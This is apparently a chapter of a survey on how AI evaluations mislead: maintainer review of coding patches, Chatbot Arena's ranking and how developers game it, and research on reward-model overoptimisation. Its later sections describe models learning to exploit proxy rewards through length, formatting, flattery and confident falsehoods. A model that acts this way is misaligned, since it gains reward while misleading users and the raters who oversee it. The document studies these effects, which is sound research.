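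Some objections that look like matters of taste are predictions that the code will cause problems later. In one FrontierCode task, a model had to add a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. The task's criteria still treat this as grounds for rejection, because if someone later changes what LOG_WARNING does, only the first line will change. An engineer could test for this by changing LOG_WARNING and checking that every line changes with it, but only after a reviewer has foreseen the problem.

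*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) applies a similar idea without requiring anyone to foresee a particular fault. An agent makes a second edit on top of a first one written by a person or an agent, and the benchmark's tests then check whether the finished code works. If one kind of code is harder to build on, more of the second edits made to it should fail.

Some of what maintainers call quality is separate from how well the code works. Two versions of a function may work equally well for years, and a reviewer may still find one easier to read. METR's categories are too broad to show how many rejections were for reasons like this.

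### Human judgement as a standard

On average, the maintainers rated the 47 human patches as 90% of the way to something they could merge, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or higher. When they rejected a patch that had originally been merged, it was mostly over finishing touches.

A project can reject a fix it once merged without anyone having judged inconsistently, because its standards may have risen since then and the reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The study can't separate these causes from differences of opinion. It also has no direct measure of how often two reviewers agree, because only scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study and METR divided the patches between them.

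Fussiness about finishing touches explains only part of the models' low acceptance rate. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell by about a third, from 34.9 points to 23.8.

The reviewers may also have guessed who wrote some patches. A maintainer might recognise an old fix from their own project, which would make even the 68% too high, and AI-written code has patterns that an experienced reader can spot. Outside a blind review, the suspicion alone can count against a patch. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) looked at contributions that maintainers had labelled as low-value AI output. Most of the maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons the others gave ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me".

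The choice between tests and reviewers as a standard depends on the kind of error each produces as well as the amount. Errors in fixed tests repeat every time. Random disagreement among reviewers is less dangerous in training because it tends to average out over many judgements, but errors that most reviewers share do not average out. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 28 of the merged patches came with tests. In 17 cases, anyone who ran those tests on the unfixed code would have seen them pass, so they could not have shown that the fix worked.

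Acceptance by maintainers is also a proxy, though it covers more than the tests do. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents with human ones merged into the same projects over the same period. The odds that a merged pull request later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents.

### Newer models and the disputed trend

METR does not conclude that models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt per task and could not revise its work after review, whereas human contributors usually do. METR thinks better instructions would probably remove many of the complaints about quality. It studied only one benchmark and one way of running the models, none of which was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

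METR's finding on the rate of progress is weaker than its finding on the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the difference was in the opposite direction.

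The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bolder conclusion from the same five acceptance rates, that models had not become better at programming for over a year. Its author left out one model at a time, fitted a line to the others and checked how well the line predicted the omitted model's rate. A flat line did best, with a squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a rising line.

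Five points are too few to support that. The flat line also beat a version with a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117), although METR reports a large rise in acceptance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With so little data, this method can favour a flat line even when acceptance has improved.

Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review on models from 2026, and METR's *Notes*, its running list of smaller studies, included no repeat as of mid-November. Informal reports suggest that AI contributions have improved. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal emulator library called SwiftTerm, estimates that 80% of the pull requests it receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), de Icaza writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year.

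A larger study seems to suggest the opposite. In June 2026, a US export control order made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (95% confidence interval: -1.4 to +4.3).

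But this hardly tested maintainers' standards. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Even before Fable 5 came out, the developers were merging more than 90% of pull requests within a week, so a better model could not raise the figure much. Hua suspects that they mostly gave the models work that the older model could already do.

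FrontierCode comes closer to METR's question for current models. On version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5. These are weighted scores, not acceptance rates. Programs and LLM judges, rather than maintainers, apply the written criteria to each patch, which brings back the risk of loopholes. Lu and colleagues explain that each task's author looks for loopholes by playing a lazy or hostile programmer and trying to pass with a solution they know is wrong.

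## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by which answer visitors prefer

Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking of language models based on visitors' votes. Visitors ask whatever they like, read two answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses no tests or written criteria. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

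### From votes to ratings

When a visitor types a prompt, the site sends it to two models without naming them. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count towards the ranking if the visitor already knew the names.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, to all the votes at once. It treats a tie as half a win for each side. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as shared opponents connect them. Arena's scale has larger numbers than the version of the formula given earlier:

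P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(RA - RB)/400))

RA and RB are the two models' ratings. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(-0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, it should win only 51.4% of the time.

### The case for counting votes

This design avoids several of SWE-bench's faults. It has no stored answers for developers to train on and no tests that require a particular function name. The judge is the person who asked the question and knows what they wanted. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. Visitors also bring new prompts every day, which even the site's critics grant should make overfitting harder. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, as more people wrote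 in Russian, Chinese and other languages.

But some of the prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 short conversations that the site had sent to models from Cohere, an AI developer. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank the collection by an average of 20%, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The prompts also reflect the visitors' particular interests. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

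### Private tests and the luckiest variant

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers tested many variants in private and published a score only for the one they released. In the first three months of 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic labs. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

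As with the SWE-bench scores, the top scorer among equally good variants has probably been lucky, here in the visitors, prompts and opponents it got. Let s be the standard error, the typical size of the error in a rating. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two equal variants will score 0.56s above its true rating on average. The top scorer of ten will be about 1.54s above, and the top scorer of 27 about 2.0s above. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants but in proportion to s, which shrinks as votes accumulate.

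Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error s was about 11 points, so the best of ten copies would gain about 17 points by chance and the best of 27 about 22.

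Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error and differed only by statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the highest of many scores benefits from that noise. Arena's objection to the claimed size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to argue that private testing can add far more, though it gives the gain as 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, and the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

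A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error of a variant's score is about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants would then gain about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, by luck. Ties would reduce both numbers. The expected gain from luck also shrinks after release, because new votes don't systematically favour the chosen variant. It halves once the site has collected as many new votes as old ones.

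Real differences between variants persist as new votes come in. If ten variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 31 points above their average. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is fair if the variant that wins votes is also the best one to use. If the variants differ mainly in how they present the same content, developers will select for presentation, and more votes will not correct that.

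Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. The independent researcher Simon Willison was disappointed that the site's first public responses did not address cherry-picking. He argued that keeping scores unpublished encourages developers to game the ranking and prevents the public from seeing how well their other attempts did.

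The rules have only partly changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. If they release one of those variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting the number of variants and permanently publishing every score.

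### How little separates first from second

Small errors matter because the leading models' ratings are often close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly.

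In an older public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the removed votes were losses by one of them to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets weigh heavily in the Bradley-Terry formula because, if a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up.

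This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that first place was close to a tie. Rankings that don't depend on human taste have the same problem. When language models judged the answers, removing 9 of 49,938 verdicts changed the leader, and for NBA teams it took removing 17 of 109,892 games.

MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change than Chatbot Arena's, and Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to do it. They attribute this to its 80 carefully written questions and its expert judges. But MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have left wider gaps between them.

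The Chatbot Arena ranking is also open to deliberate manipulation. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred fake votes, among 1.7 million real ones, could change the top of the ranking. Although the site hides the models' names, an attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer.

### Training on the visitors' questions

Developers who run their models on their own systems see every prompt the site sends to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small company Reka.

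Arena disputed the paper's claim that little of the data went to open models, and put their share at 40.9%. The paper's lowest figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest labs tend to have several of them.

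To measure how much Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the site. They then tested the copies against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge in place of human voters. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

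Arena objected that nobody had measured this gain on Chatbot Arena itself. ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the 112% doesn't measure a gain in the public ranking. It may partly reflect which answers GPT-4o rates highly.

It is also unclear how much of the gain was overfitting. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the improvement did not carry over. But practice at answering open questions might make a model more useful without teaching it new facts. A better check would be to have people outside the site use the three models for their own work.

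Old ratings can become misleading as the prompts change. For example, a model that is good at code keeps its old rating if the site retires it before coding questions become common. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. Under its current policy, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models.

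### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The public couldn't download that version, and Willison told The Verge that the score was therefore "completely worthless to me".

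The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. The site then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd a week after the launch.

The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models' scores often differ only slightly, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the gap between the two versions. Still, visitors clearly preferred the special version, and people who chose Llama 4 because of its rank got a different model.

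Meta had not broken any explicit rule. Its spokesperson said the company experimented with many custom variants, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test sets. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its policy. Under the current rules, a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

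Meta had made a model that appealed to the voters. Contamination didn't cause this episode, and luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Whether that counts as overfitting depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure. The score of 1417 was an accurate record of which answers visitors preferred, but it was misleading for buyers who took it as a measure of general ability, especially because they couldn't get the model.

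### Separating style from substance

The site's organisers had been worried about style since at least August 2024, when visitors were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a statistical correction called style control. It adds a term to the formula, so that the predicted result depends on the difference between the answers' styles as well as the difference between the models' ratings:

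P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB + g × z)))

Here z is the difference in length divided by the combined length. Comparing an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of 500 gives a z of 0.02, while comparing 40 with 20 gives 0.33. The weight g is fitted to the votes along with the ratings. It is large if visitors tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it. The formula has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

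After this correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had by far the largest effect.

Formatting can make a large difference to a model's score. If the 65.5% preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found reflected a liking for lists alone, and Chatbot Arena's visitors shared it, a model that always used lists would lead an otherwise identical model that never did by about 111 points. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that people and other judges also tend to favour links, bold text and emoji, and warns that models can exploit these preferences to rank higher on Chatbot Arena.

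Style control can't establish why a longer answer won. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an answer may be long because it explains the reasoning behind a solution, which also makes it better. The correction then removes credit that the model deserved. They proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. The correction also uses one average weight for each feature, although a list may be helpful in an answer about packing and out of place in a letter of condolence.

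A larger problem is that style control adjusts only for the features in its formula. When Maverick's experimental version was ranked with style control, it fell only from second to fifth, still far above 32nd. The rest of its advantage may have come from better answers or from tone. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to cover emoji and emotional tone after noticing that newer models sounded more expressive. Even this version has no term for flattery without emoji or for confident false statements. A developer who knows which features the formula includes can look for other appealing habits.

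By October 2026, the site's default ranking included style control, according to *Chatbot Arena* by the independent tracker LLM Reference. The tracker's data ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first.

### Votes for wrong answers

Surge AI examined 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors skim the answers and reward length, bold text and emoji. Surge AI sells human ratings of AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free ones. The votes it disagreed with were also not necessarily wrong, because the visitors may have wanted something that Surge AI's reviewers didn't value. GPT-4 ranked more than 40 places above Vicuna-13b, which would be hard to explain if votes were unrelated to quality.

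Its two examples are more persuasive than its percentage because anyone can check them. In one, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). The site records only what voters think before they try an answer's advice, and someone who voted for the cake pan answer would probably have wanted to change their vote after baking with it.

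### A business that ranks its customers

Arena makes its money by selling evaluations based on human feedback to AI labs and other companies. In June 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the service's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the rate in January as $30 million and reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

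The companies that Arena ranks are also among its customers. This isn't evidence that Arena favours them, and outsiders can check part of its work because it publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data. But its business also gives developers a steady supply of information about what voters like. Under its policy, when Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares the conversations with the developer to help improve the model. This may make the model more useful, but it also makes the model easier to tune to the ranking.

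Arena now measures some qualities that votes can miss. In March 2026 it described BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge questions based on nonsensical premises. A visitor who believes such a premise probably won't mark a model down for accepting it. Among more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%.

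## Training against a learned model of human preference

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge finished models, but during training a reward model scores responses in place of people. The language model can learn to exploit any difference between those scores and what people would have chosen. This can lead to reward-model overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to predict stalls or falls.

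### A large model in the role of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of comparisons, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in place of the human.

1. A language model from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
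2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether its answers were really improving.

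The experiments used two methods to optimise the proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself to raise the score.

One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model, on a scale where the starting model averages zero. Of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with 0.90 on the proxy and -0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve.

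### How far the model has moved

The curves depend on how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer))

The average is over the new model's answers, and the logarithm is natural. If the two models behave identically, KL is 0. If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave 2% of the time, the ratio is 50 and KL is about 3.9. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n - (n - 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

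With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a - b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a - b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon the improvement reverses. For best-of-n sampling, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold score is 0.8 at a distance d of 1, peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and returns to 0 when d is 5. The curve for reinforcement learning bends more gently because log d grows slowly, and it returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

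Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. KL distances also can't be compared between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. In comments on the LessWrong post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers said they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

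Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. This result is tentative because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model.

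Random error in the proxy can't explain why gold scores fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. When answers are selected for a high proxy score, half of the gain is then real, on average. This is the winner's curse again, which makes the gain smaller than the proxy score suggests but doesn't lower average quality. Gold scores fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation favours. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

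### A worked example with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Starting share | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

True acceptability is the probability that an answer is good enough. The proxy reward weights true acceptability at 60% and an irrelevant feature at 40%. C has the most of this feature, so it gets the highest reward even though it is the worst answer.

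In the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, each answer's new share is proportional to its starting share × exp(s × reward), where s is the strength of optimisation. At s = 10, the reward gap of 0.14 between A and B multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by exp(1.4), or about 4. Gans gives the starting acceptability as 0.743 and the eventual limit as 0.4, and the values in between follow from the formula.

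| Strength s | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 28 | 91.6% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
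| 500 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 | 3.90 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is almost gone, optimisation can raise the reward further only by replacing A with C. As optimisation strength increases from 28 to 500, the average proxy reward rises by 0.02 and true acceptability falls by 0.46.

A developer who tested this reward model in the usual way, on pairs of different answers from the starting model, would find little wrong with it. It scores the better answer higher in 92% of these pairs, because nearly all of them consist of A and B. Its mistakes involve an answer that the starting model rarely produces but that training makes common.

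The decline also depends on a small difference in reward. If C's reward were 0.60 instead of 0.64, A would have the highest reward and stronger optimisation would bring acceptability steadily closer to 0.9. An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always lead to a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies conditions for other patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. The pattern depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the answers that end up with the highest scores.

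### Do the curves apply to real people?

The gold model always gave the same response the same score, and it did not change during the experiment. Human raters are less consistent. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, cite typical agreement rates between raters of 60% to 75%.

In a test reported in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), researchers trained models on comparisons by 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, then had people compare the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. As optimisation increased, the trained models won more often up to a point and then less often, so this pattern also occurs when people both provide the labels and judge the outcome.

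When a single, consistent GPT-4 judge replaced the crowdworkers in both roles, the decline disappeared. It came back when the researchers simulated a varied group of judges and added random errors. They argue that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. If so, experiments with a perfectly consistent gold model may understate the problem. But Gao and colleagues saw a decline without any noise, so consistency doesn't fully prevent it. AlpacaFarm's reward models had about 7 billion parameters, more than any of Gao and colleagues' proxies, which may be why AlpacaFarm's models held up better under a consistent judge.

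Human labels still worked best for pleasing people. According to *AlpacaFarm*, reinforcement learning on the crowdworkers' comparisons produced a model that won 55% of its human-judged matches, compared with 50% for a model trained on GPT-4's comparisons and 44% for the model before this training.

Answers that mislead raters are a harder problem than noise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that their experiment leaves this out. In their set-up, a fall in the gold score shows that the proxy has gone wrong. But if an answer fools the raters, the reward model learns to reward it and new human votes also favour it, so no measured score falls. The curves thus measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, but not whether the raters' choices served them well.

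Some preferences that could cause this are already known. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises earlier findings that raters and reward models both favour answers that match the user's views, and that much of the measured gain from training on preferences comes from longer answers. In AlpacaFarm, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Even the gold model's scores could be odd. Among 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy scored "a pothole" highest, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than "a sponge".

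### The 2026 re-examination

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL that the developer allows, the best attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

The argument makes the simplifying assumption that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. However a developer uses the comparisons, the result can't on average beat the best of those 2M answers, whose expected quality grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. K sets a separate limit, because a model that must stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers even if it knows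 them. The smaller limit applies, so extra data is wasted when K is the bottleneck. If data is the bottleneck, extra optimisation is wasted or harmful.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public set of Arena conversations and generated up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A formula in which gains grow with the square root of M explained 80.3%, and one in which they grow in proportion to M explained 57.1%.

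The steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy. That fit was statistically indistinguishable from the proposed formula's, although the larger proxies favoured the proposed formula. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

If the formula holds far outside the tested range, further improvement from data alone soon requires far more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 1.02. A second increase of that size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also recommend raising the KL limit in line with log M, so ten times as much data would justify raising the limit by only about 2.3.

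These results refine the 2022 curves. The new formula accounts for the initial rise with the square root of KL and adds a limit set by the data, but it describes the height of the peak, not the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model. They leave training the model and testing the formula on human preferences to future work.

### Penalties and early stopping

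The standard precaution is to subtract a distance penalty from the reward, so that training maximises reward - w × KL. The weight w is 1/s in the three-answer example. A weight of about 0.036 would stop the model at its best point, and a weight of 0.005 would let acceptability fall to 0.555. But a developer who knows only the proxy rewards can't tell which weight is right.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

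Staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee safety either, because even a small change can do harm if it affects the part of the answer that matters. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th training steps, while its KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01. Over the same period, its answers became more confident and lawyerly in style.

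Stopping early requires some measurement other than the reward being optimised. Gao and colleagues used the gold model for this in their experiment. A developer training on public ratings, as OpenAI did for an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, has to find another measurement. A fixed stopping point won't work, because overoptimisation can begin at different points in training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions, as Ye and Benton (2026) observed in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They also found the damage hard to reverse.

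### Several reward models at once

Coste and colleagues tried to detect answers that a reward model is likely to score wrongly. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The five models' scores tend to differ more for unusual kinds of answer than for familiar ones. In the three-answer example, only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs include C, so the reward models would have little evidence about C and might give it widely different scores.

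They combined the five scores in three ways. One was a simple average. Another took the lowest score, so an answer does well only if all five models rate it highly. The third took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

A separate gold model with 7 billion parameters scored the results, and in some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, both cautious methods prevented any visible decline in the gold score, but the simple average did not when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

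In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the weight had to be 0.2, which considerably limited the model's improvement.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects that the extra reward models take memory and computing power, though Coste and colleagues consider these requirements modest because all five start from the same pretrained model. A more basic limitation is that disagreement reveals only errors that differ between the models. If most raters like flattery, all five reward models will learn to reward it, and even the lowest of their scores for a flattering answer will be high.

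Skipping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that adjust the language model directly on the human comparisons.

### Updating the reward during training

People can mark down a new trick only if developers ask them to rate outputs from the trained model. In the three-answer example, C appears in about 4% of pairs from the starting model but about 41% from the model at strength 100. Raters who compare the newer outputs therefore see C often, and a reward model refitted to their choices can score C below A.

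Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula, but did not test, that dividing the same total distance into k equal stages and refitting the reward model before each would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of stages would therefore add the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

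Ye and Benton tried to get more out of each round by collecting written criticism as well as scores. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model played the expert, and the reward model was based on the model being trained. For comparison, they first trained directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 gradings and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Training on the model's own grades instead, and stopping at the best checkpoint, achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans.

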